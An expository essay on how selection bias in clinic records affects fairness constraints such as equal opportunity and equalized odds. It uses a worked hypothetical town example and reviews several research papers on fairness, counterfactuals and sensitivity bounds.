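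Suppose a population has 9,000 high-status and 3,000 low-status people. Half of each class tests positive on some test. Two thirds of the people who test positive are ill, and so are one third of those who test negative. The best rule flags everyone who tests positive. Among low-status people, it flags 1,000 who are ill and 500 who are healthy.

Now suppose that 60 percent of ill low-status people are missing from the data. Among low-status people with a positive result, only 400 who are ill remain, along with all 500 who are healthy. A model that minimizes errors in these data will not flag any low-status people.

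An equal-opportunity constraint, which requires equal true positive rates in both classes, prevents this. The best rule satisfies the constraint because it finds two thirds of the ill people in each class. The missing people were a random selection of the ill, so their absence doesn't change the rate. A model that flagged no low-status people would have a true positive rate of zero for them, so it could not flag any ill high-status people either. Compared with the best rule, flagging nobody would make 100 fewer errors among low-status people in the data but 1,500 more among high-status people. The model therefore keeps the best rule for both classes.

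Blum and Stangl prove that the constraint recovers the best rule if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0

Here r is the affected group's share of the population, η is the share of people for whom the best rule is wrong, and β is the chance that an ill member of the affected group stays in the data. The formula compares the errors the constraint prevents in one group with those it seems to cause in the other. In the example, r is 0.25, η is one third and β is 0.4, so the left side is 0.23. If the affected group makes up less than half of the population and the best rule is wrong for less than a third of people, the condition holds no matter how many ill people are missing, as long as some remain.

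The proof also assumes that the best rule flags the same share of each group, that its errors are spread evenly and that data is unlimited. These assumptions imply that both groups have the same base rate.

The town does not fit this model, because its high-status records are also selected. In both classes, most people in the clinic's records with a positive marker are ill, so training a model to minimize errors on those records would produce the marker rule with or without the constraint. The marker rule is right for 89 percent of the town, but a rule that flagged nobody would be right for 90 percent, because fewer than half of the townspeople with a positive marker are ill. A clinic might still prefer the marker rule, since missing a disease is usually worse than a false alarm. Either way, equalizing error rates does not correct a base rate that is too high in both classes.

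### Equal opportunity or equalized odds

Blum and Stangl then vary the type of bias. In one version, no one is missing, but the data record some ill members of the affected group as healthy. In another, people are missing and some of the remaining labels are wrong. The table shows whether each method can recover the best rule, given enough data and suitable values of r, η and the amount of bias.

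| Method | Ill people missing | Ill people recorded as healthy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-opportunity constraint | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized-odds constraint | Yes | No | No |
| Reweighting the affected group | Yes | Yes | No |

Equalized odds fails with wrong labels because it also compares false positive rates. If the best rule flags an ill person recorded as healthy, this counts as a false positive. The best rule then seems to have a higher false positive rate in the affected group, so the constraint excludes it. Equal opportunity avoids this problem because it compares only true positive rates.

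Reweighting can fail when two errors cancel out in the share of positive labels. Suppose a quarter of the affected group is ill and a rule exists that identifies them perfectly, but half of the ill people are recorded as healthy and two thirds of the healthy people are missing from the data. A quarter of the remaining records still have a positive label, the same share as in the other group. Reweighting then changes nothing, even though half of the people the rule would flag have the wrong label.

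Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, describe Blum and Stangl's result as being about equalized odds, whereas Blum and Stangl mainly recommend equal opportunity. The two accounts are compatible because Akpinar and colleagues examine the case in which ill people are missing but all labels are correct, where both constraints work under the same condition. Their version of the condition omits the term −rη, but their simulation values also satisfy the original.

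### How much data the constraint needs

Akpinar and colleagues simulated two groups with three features per person. The smaller group made up 20 percent of the population, and the best possible decision rule misclassified 40 percent of people. They deleted varying shares of the smaller group's positive cases, trained a logistic regression with an equalized-odds constraint, and measured how often its decisions matched that rule's. They repeated each simulation 50 times.

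The model matched the best rule in 83.7 percent of cases on average when trained on 300 examples, 94.2 percent with 3,000 and 98.2 percent with 30,000. When 90 percent of the smaller group's positive cases were missing, the model trained on 300 examples matched the best rule for only about 64 percent of that group.

The constraint could do harm in smaller datasets. With 3,000 examples, an ordinary model came closer to the best rule than the constrained model did if no more than 20 percent of the positive cases were missing. The constrained model did better at almost every level of bias only when it had 30,000 examples. These labels were very noisy, so an easier task might need less data. But the regression had only seven parameters, and a hospital's model usually has many more, so it might need more data.

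The constraint failed when the base rates differed. In one simulation, the best rule flagged 50 percent of the smaller group and 80 percent of the larger one. The constrained model then agreed with the best rule for only 42.3 percent of the smaller group, which is worse than tossing a coin. The best rule had a true positive rate of 60 percent in the smaller group and 86 percent in the larger one, so a model that must equalize these rates can't match it, even with unlimited data.

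Deleting people from the smaller group regardless of their label left the model with few examples of them, and a fairness constraint can't replace the lost information. As a result, agreement for the group's members fell to 69.4 percent when 99 percent of the group was missing.

In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2024) prove that the conditions under which the equal opportunity constraint works in the original model are necessary as well as sufficient. They also show that the best rule's errors need not be spread evenly, as long as the error rate stays below a fixed limit for every kind of person and the base rates are equal.

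Their proof starts from the effect of the bias on each person's predicted risk. If people are missing but the labels are correct, a true risk p becomes

p / ((1 − c)p + c)

where c is the chance that a healthy member of the group stays in the data, divided by the chance for an ill member. This is the odds-ratio rule in another form, so the effect of a constraint is again to choose a threshold for each group.

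Sharma and Deshpande also prove a version for any population and any type of model. It requires that the most accurate model in the full population already satisfies equal opportunity and is robust, and that the bias is within certain limits. The marker rule has equal true positive rates in both classes, but developers with only selected data can't confirm that the most accurate model for the full population does too.

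### Tests on student records

In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) tested several corrections on real data to which they had added bias. They used records of students in a Portuguese course and in two online courses, where women and men passed at similar rates. They treated these records as a fair population and removed some students before training. Because they kept the original records, they could test each model on both biased and unbiased data. They had used the same approach in a shorter study, *Influence of Label and Selection Bias on Fairness Interventions* (2025), and found that other characteristics of a dataset also affect how well a correction works.

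One of their procedures randomly removed men who had passed and women who had failed. This selection on the label makes men look less successful than they are. Unlike the clinic's testing, it works in opposite directions in the two groups, so it can create a link between sex and results without greatly changing the overall pass rate. It is therefore closer to the condition in Theorem 1 than the lab example is.

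Legast and colleagues compared eight correction methods with three types of model and found that the methods' success depended on the type of bias. They expected reweighing to work well against selection, since it partly reverses it. But they note, following Favier and colleagues, that reweighing can't restore the original distribution.

The models showed no trade-off between fairness and accuracy when tested on unbiased data. Other studies often find one because their test data are as biased as their training data. This agrees with the Adult experiment, in which the averaged predictor looked worst in the selected data but did best in the target.

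Selection in the test data distorted all five measures of accuracy and fairness. Demographic parity looked worse than it was when the procedure removed successful men and unsuccessful women, and better than it was when the procedure mainly removed men with low marks. The equalized-odds gap changed less than most of the other measures. In theory, it should not change at all if removal depends only on sex and the pass-or-fail result, but removing men with low marks also changes which students remain in the pass and fail groups.

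## When the assumptions fail

The case for equalized odds relies on the lab-test graph, in which class and disease are unrelated in the town and nothing else affects who gets tested. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly in a real clinic. Some violations leave the error rates in the records correct but break their link with counterfactual fairness, while others make the error rates themselves misleading.

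### When class and illness affect each other

As the British census data showed, people in poor health are much less likely to have paid work, and causation probably runs both ways. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) found that when long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania lost their jobs, their death rate in the following year was 50 to 100 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and twenty years later it was still 10 to 15 percent higher. In the other direction, *The Economic Consequences of Hospital Admissions* (Dobkin, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2018) found that going into hospital reduced the later earnings of insured Americans in their fifties by roughly a fifth.

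Jobs and earnings are only part of class, and the size of these effects surely varies between diseases. But the effects make it hard to defend the assumption that class and disease are linked only through selection.

Suppose low status causes disease in the town, so that 15 percent of low-status people and 5 percent of high-status people are ill. As before, the chance of being tested is 80 percent for ill high-status people, 30 percent for healthy high-status people, 60 percent for ill low-status people and 10 percent for healthy low-status people. Selection then exaggerates the real difference, so that 51.4 percent of low-status people in the records are ill, compared with 12.3 percent of high-status people.

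The disease looks the same in rich and poor patients, so the marker rule still flags 80 percent of ill people and 10 percent of healthy people in each class, both in the records and in the town. Equalized odds therefore holds. But the rule is no longer counterfactually fair. Some low-status people are ill only because of their class, and if they had been rich, their chance of being flagged would have been 10 percent instead of 80.

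Equal error rates also don't mean equal risk. In the town, 29.6 percent of flagged high-status people are ill, compared with 58.5 percent of flagged low-status people. A doctor estimating a patient's risk needs to know the patient's status, which the marker rule discards.

If illness lowers people's status instead, the marker rule remains counterfactually fair, since changing someone's class would not change their disease or their marker. But class then helps predict who in the town is ill, so the best fair model is no longer the most accurate one there. The table gives the marker rule's properties under different relations between class and disease.

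| Relation in the town | Counterfactually fair? | Equalized odds? | Demographic parity in the town? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class and disease are unrelated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Class affects disease | No | Yes | No |
| Disease affects class | Yes | Yes | No |
| Upbringing affects both | Yes | Yes | No |
| Class affects the marker directly | No | No, unless effects cancel | No, unless effects cancel |

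One reply is that counterfactual fairness is too strict when class causes disease. A test that finds an illness caused by poverty does not seem unfair to the poor. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) describes a narrower version called path-specific fairness, in which developers decide which effects of the protected attribute are acceptable. Its example is Berkeley admissions, where women more often applied to competitive departments. Some researchers treat the effect of gender through choice of department as fair and any direct effect as unfair.

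A clinic could likewise accept effects of class that pass through the disease and reject all others. The marker rule would then be fair, and equalized odds would again be a natural check, because it compares people with the same disease status. Deciding which paths are acceptable is a moral judgment that can't be made from the data.

### When severity affects who gets tested

The error rates in the records match those in the town only if, among people with the same class and disease status, the chance of a test is unrelated to the marker. Zhu and colleagues prove a general version of this result but call its condition unrealistic, because in most real data other variables also affect who enters the dataset. In medicine, disease severity is probably one of them.

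Suppose that in the earlier town, where 10 percent of each class is ill, half of the ill people have a severe form. The marker detects 90 percent of severe cases and 50 percent of mild ones in both classes. The clinic tests 80 percent of ill high-status people, regardless of severity. Low-status people with severe disease always come for a test, and those with mild disease never do.

| | High status, severe | High status, mild | Low status, severe | Low status, mild |
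|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill people in the town | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Tested | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Tested, with a positive marker | 1,800 | 1,000 | 2,250 | 0 |

In the records, the marker detects 90 percent of ill low-status people (2,250 of 2,500) and 70 percent of ill high-status people (2,800 of 4,000). In the town, it would detect 70 percent of ill people in both groups. The records show this difference because conditioning on the disease doesn't close the path class → test ← severity → marker.

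A hospital that tried to correct this apparent unfairness would make the rule unfair to low-status people. It could bring the low-status rate in the records down to 70 percent by ignoring two in nine of that group's positive markers, but the rule would then detect only 54 percent of ill low-status people in the town.

The records can also hide a real gap. If the marker detected 70 percent of severe and 40 percent of mild cases among low-status people, it would detect 55 percent of all their cases in the town, but the records would show 70 percent, the same as for high-status people.

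In the first of these cases, the problem would show up in the earlier check that the odds ratio between the classes is the same at every lab result. If healthy people have the same chances of being tested as before, the odds ratio is 0.41 among people with a positive marker and 1.6 among those with a negative one.

The best remedy is to record severity. A developer could then see that the marker detects 90 percent of severe cases in both classes. But the records contain no low-status people with mild disease, so the developer would have to test some or assume that the marker works equally well for mild disease in both classes. A coarse measure of severity would remove only part of the bias.

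### When error rates carry over to the population

Pfohl and colleagues examine more generally whether a model's fairness in selected data carries over to the full population. They draw separate graphs for features that cause the label and features that the label causes, as in the lab example. In the second case, the groups can differ through label shift, where the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both, or presentation shift, where it is equally common but looks different. Another graph combines the two shifts, and any of these graphs can have arrows into a selection variable.

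A town where class affects disease has label shift. If poor patients' other illnesses changed their lab values, the town would have presentation shift, and even a model that never uses class could have different error rates for poor and rich patients.

Pfohl and colleagues use the term separation for equalized odds applied to a score R. They compare how common a score is in one group with how common it is overall, among people with the same disease status. This ratio, P(R | Y, A) / P(R | Y), is always 1 under separation. The ratio in the population equals the ratio in the selected data multiplied by two factors, and there are two ways to write them:

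- P(S = 1 | Y, A) / P(S = 1 | Y) and P(S = 1 | Y, R) / P(S = 1 | Y, R, A)
- P(S = 1 | Y, R) / P(S = 1 | Y) and P(S = 1 | Y, A) / P(S = 1 | Y, R, A)

If the ratio in the selected data is 1 and both factors in either line are 1, the model satisfies separation in the population.

In the original town, 80 percent of ill high-status people are tested, compared with 70 percent of all ill people. For an ill high-status person with a positive marker, the factors in the first line are 0.8/0.7 and 0.7/0.8, which cancel. The factors in the second line are 0.7/0.7 and 0.8/0.8, which both equal 1. Separation therefore carries over to the town, even though selection depends on class.

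This conflicts with the paper's own summary, in which the best possible model for the selected data satisfies separation in the population only under label shift, and only if neither selection nor the model depends on the group. A supplementary table also marks separation as not guaranteed whenever selection depends on the group, even if it depends on the label too.

The restriction on selection is too strict. Under label shift, the features depend only on the disease, so any model that uses only the features satisfies separation in the population, even if selection changes which model the developers end up with. For data without selection, the paper notes that separation holds under label shift for any model that does not use the group, however poor.

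Selection can change whether the records show this property. They do if entry depends on disease and class, as in the lab example. They may not if entry depends on both class and the features, or on class and something that affects the features, such as severity. In the severity example, the ratio for ill low-status people with a positive marker is 1.16 in the records. The factors in the first line are 0.77 and 1.12. The product of all three numbers is 1, so the rule satisfies separation in the town, although it appears not to in the records.

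Pfohl and colleagues also simulated selection, but they examined calibration, so their simulation does not settle the question about separation. They trained models on 50,000 selected cases and tested them on 20,000 from the full population. In one version, positive cases had a 50 percent chance of entry in the first group and 25 percent in the second, while all negative cases had an 80 percent chance. The odds-ratio rule implies that a true risk of 50 percent should look like 38 percent in the first group and 24 percent in the second. In another version, entry depended only on the label, at 80 percent for positive cases and 40 percent for negative ones, so the same true risk should look like 67 percent in both groups.

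For models that used the group as an input, the simulated calibration curves matched this pattern.

Separation has limited value as a check because even a poor model can satisfy it. A coin toss, for example, has equal error rates in every group, so it satisfies equalized odds despite being useless.

Other measures can differ between groups for harmless reasons. If 5 percent of high-status people and 15 percent of low-status people are ill, the marker rule is wrong for 10.5 percent of the first group and 11.5 percent of the second. Pfohl and colleagues suggest weighting the population so that it has the same share of ill people as the group under study. Under label shift, this removes the gap for any model that does not use group membership. They warn that such comparisons may be invalid in selected data unless developers state how people entered the dataset.

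### Disputes over the counterfactual

Developers usually estimate what a person's features would have been in another group by using a causal model in which each variable depends on its causes and on background influences, called noise. Fawkes and colleagues argue that the usual models give the wrong answer in selected data.

These models assume that all noise is independent and that the protected attribute has no cause in common with the other variables. Together, these assumptions imply ignorability, which means that the features people would have had in a given group are unrelated to the group they actually belong to. A randomized trial achieves this by assigning people to groups at random.

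Fawkes and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from college grades and an entrance exam, with sex as a protected attribute. Ignorability would mean that the men who applied would have looked just like the female applicants if they had been born female. But if they had been born female, some of these men might never have applied, or even gone to college, and in the 1950s most would not have applied.

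Sex at birth is close to random in the general population, so Fawkes and colleagues accept ignorability there. Their Proposition 3 states when it survives selection:

P(S(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a) = P(S(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a′)

Here S(a′) is whether the person would have entered the dataset if they had belonged to group a′. Suppose 10 percent of men and 5 percent of women apply to law school. The equation then requires that men would have been half as likely to apply if they had been born female, whatever their grades. For example, men whose grades give them a 60 percent chance of applying would have had a 30 percent chance.

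This condition fails in the town when disease is one of the features. Ill high-status people are 2.3 times as likely to be tested as high-status people in general (80 against 35 percent). If they had been of low status, they would have been 4 times as likely to be tested as low-status people in general (60 against 15 percent). Under the testing pattern of 80, 30, 40 and 15 percent, in which selection creates no link, both ratios are 2.3 and the condition holds.

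Fawkes and colleagues also derive a test for real datasets. In Adult, the census data on income, women are about 0.48 times as likely as men to appear. Adult includes every woman in the census who meets fixed conditions, such as working more than zero hours, so her chance of inclusion is 1. By the equation, her chance of inclusion as a man would have to be about 2.1, which is impossible. Therefore, no model of the usual kind can give the right counterfactuals for sex in Adult. A dataset that passes the test may still violate ignorability.

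They also prove that a predictor that is fair according to such a model satisfies demographic parity in the selected data. Under the model, the whole difference in illness between rich and poor patients in the clinic's records would be an effect of class. Developers who relied on the model would reject the counterfactually fair marker rule because the rule violates demographic parity in those records.

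This criticism does not refute the argument for equalized odds, since Anthis and Veitch include selection in their graph, and it supports their choice of equalized odds over demographic parity. But it shows that developers can't learn the counterfactuals by fitting an ordinary causal model to the records. Path-specific fairness has the same problem, because the usual methods for estimating effects along separate paths also need independent noise.

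The argument is harder to apply to social class than to sex. Fawkes and colleagues leave out race because a child's race is associated with the family's education, income and neighbourhood from birth, so ignorability fails even without selection. Social class surely raises the same difficulty.

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, agrees with Fawkes and colleagues that selection bias is a serious problem but disputes other parts of their paper. They take counterfactual fairness to require that any cause of a protected attribute is protected too. Silva, who helped to introduce counterfactual fairness, replies that the definition lets developers use such causes and leaves the choice of protected attributes to them. On Silva's reading, if upbringing affects both adult class and disease, a clinic would have to decide whether upbringing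 should count as protected.

They also disagree about an applicant whose disability halves the time available for study. Fawkes and colleagues argue that the usual models would treat this exceptional person as an average applicant without the disability. Silva replies that a fair predictor can combine the applicant's actual grade with the grade they would have had otherwise. For example, two applicants might both have a grade of 3.4. The first has the disability and would have had 3.8 without it. The second does not have it and would have had 3.0 with it. A predictor that averages each applicant's actual and hypothetical grades gives the first 3.6 and the second 3.2.

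Silva's reply works if the counterfactual grades are right. Fawkes and colleagues worry that a model fitted only to applicants may get them wrong. If only exceptional disabled people apply, their grades may match everyone else's, and the model will then estimate that the disability makes no difference and give both applicants 3.4.

Silva mainly disputes the claim by Rosenblatt and Witter (2023) that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are equivalent. The counterexample is a predictor that measures how far a person's value lies above or below their own group's average, in standard deviations. If the values follow a bell curve in both groups, the scores follow the same bell curve in both, so demographic parity holds. But counterfactual fairness can fail, because someone who scored 2 might not have scored 2 in the other group. If the correlation between a person's two possible scores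 is 0.5, their score in the other group would have been 1 on average. Nobody can measure this correlation, because nobody belongs to both groups. Silva concludes that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions.

Silva does not discuss equalized odds, so extending the argument to it is an inference. For example, disease might raise a lab value by 3 units and low status might raise it by 2, with random personal variation added. If a model subtracts 2 from each low-status patient's value, ill people have the same distribution of scores in both classes, and so do healthy people, as equalized odds requires. But the same patient might have had a different personal variation in another class, perhaps because of a different diet, and therefore a different score.

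This is consistent with Corollary 2.2, which pairs equalized odds with counterfactual fairness in the lab example, because the corollary's assumptions exclude this case. Here, class affects the lab value, the value still helps predict disease once class is known, and the model exactly cancels the effect of class.

### Bounds when the chances of entry are unknown

A clinic that can't calculate the weights needed to correct for selection may still be able to find an upper limit on a model's unfairness. Zhu and colleagues calculate such limits from a list of the variables that affect entry into the dataset.

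If the records in the severity example included a few mild low-status cases, the developers could measure the marker's detection rate in every combination of class and severity. Without outside information, they still couldn't rule out that all ill people in one class had severe disease and all those in the other had mild disease, so the two classes' detection rates could differ by up to 90 − 50 = 40 percentage points in the town. If a survey showed that half of the ill people in each class had severe disease, the developers could calculate the exact gap, which is zero. When entry depends on several variables and outside data cover only some of them, the limit falls somewhere in between.

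Zhu and colleagues also trained models with a penalty on this upper limit. They tested the method on the Adult data, law students' exam results and 3.2 million mortgage applications, after using simulated rules to remove people. The selected training data sometimes looked much fairer than the full population, and most standard fairness methods left a clear gap. Without any outside data, the new method kept the equal-opportunity gap in the full population below 0.05 on all three datasets.

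At the strictest setting, the F1 score fell by around 8 percent on the Adult dataset and by less than 1 percent on the other two. The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases the model finds. Outside data can reduce the drop. In a test on Adult that enforced demographic parity, partial outside information raised the F1 score from 0.52 to 0.59.

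These are good results for a method that needs so little information. However, the researchers created the selection themselves, so they knew which variables affected it. A clinic that left severity off its list of these variables would get too low a limit.

*The Fragility of Fairness* uses a sensitivity analysis to examine what developers can conclude if they know only people's groups, labels and predictions, plus the largest share of people who could be missing. The analysis measures how much a result could change as an assumption becomes less accurate. For each possible share of missing people, a computer searches for the largest unfairness that any causal model consistent with the data would allow.

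A few missing people can greatly change a true positive rate. In a small example, each class has 1,000 members, 50 of whom are missing from the data. Among the other 950, 95 are ill, and the marker rule finds 76 of them, or 80 percent. If the missing people are all ill and the rule misses every one, the true positive rate for the whole class is 76 of 145, or 52 percent. If it finds all 50, the rate is 87 percent. The classes' true positive rates could therefore differ by almost 35 points, while the share of people flagged could differ by only 5 points, since 5 percent of each class is missing.

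The paper's experiments on 14 common fairness datasets show a similar pattern, with demographic parity the least sensitive criterion, equalized odds more sensitive, and criteria that compare risk among people with the same prediction the most sensitive. One model was trained on Adult to satisfy equalized odds. When the researchers allowed for up to 5 percent of labels being wrong and up to 5 percent of people being missing, the upper limit on the model's unfairness reached the highest possible value.

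These are worst cases, and they don't show that the true gap is large. Demographic parity's low sensitivity is also no reason to enforce it in the lab example. Still, the analysis shows that much of the case for equalized odds depends on the causal graph. The clinic left 75 percent of the town untested. Without any assumption about them, the marker rule's true positive rate in the town could be anywhere from 7 to 98 percent. If entry depends only on disease and class, the rate is exactly 80 percent. The paper sensibly advises analysts to start with few assumptions and then check which added ones determine the result.

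### Using people without a diagnosis

A random sample of the population can help even if nobody knows who in it is ill. Suppose the clinic measures the marker in such a sample from the original town and finds it positive in 17 percent of each class. The base rate then follows from the marker's error rates in the records:

(share with a positive marker − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate) = (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10

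This gives the base rate that developers need to correct the model's inflated risks. It can also distinguish a real class difference from one that selection created. If low status causes disease, as in the earlier example, the marker is positive in 13.5 percent of high-status people and 20.5 percent of low-status people, and the formula gives the correct base rates of 5 and 15 percent.

The calculation fails when severity affects who gets tested, because the detection rates in the records are then wrong. In the severity example, it would give base rates of 10 percent for high-status people and 7.5 percent for low-status people, although the true rate is 10 percent in both groups.

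De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues, in *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?*, offer a method for cases like this. They assume that ill people and healthy people each consist of several subgroups, such as mild and severe cases among the ill, and that selection can change how common each subgroup is but not the distribution of features within it. The method needs selected data with labels and an unbiased sample without labels. It estimates the subgroups from the features, then weights the labelled data so that each subgroup has its correct share.

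In the severity example, 4,500 of the 6,500 ill people in the records have severe disease, compared with half of those in the town. Each severe case would get a weight of 0.72 and each mild case 1.63. The weighted detection rate is 70 percent, as in the town. Pooling the classes uses mild high-status cases to represent the missing mild low-status cases, which is reasonable only if mild disease looks the same in both classes. The method would also require several lab values, since a single yes-or-no marker isn't enough to identify which patients have severe disease.

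De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues tested the method on simulated datasets of 25,000 cases, with either half or a tenth of the cases labelled. They estimated the gaps between two groups in true positive rates, false positive rates and the share of positive predictions that are correct. The average error in the uncorrected estimates reached 0.25 to 0.4 under the strongest selection, while the error in the corrected estimates rose only slightly as selection became stronger. When one group had few labels, pooling both groups' labelled cases worked better than using each group's own cases.

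The simulated data had exactly the form the method assumes, and the researchers gave the method the true number of subgroups. Real diseases may not divide into subgroups so neatly. The clinic would also need an unbiased sample, but people can decline its invitation to give blood, as most of the people UK Biobank invited did.
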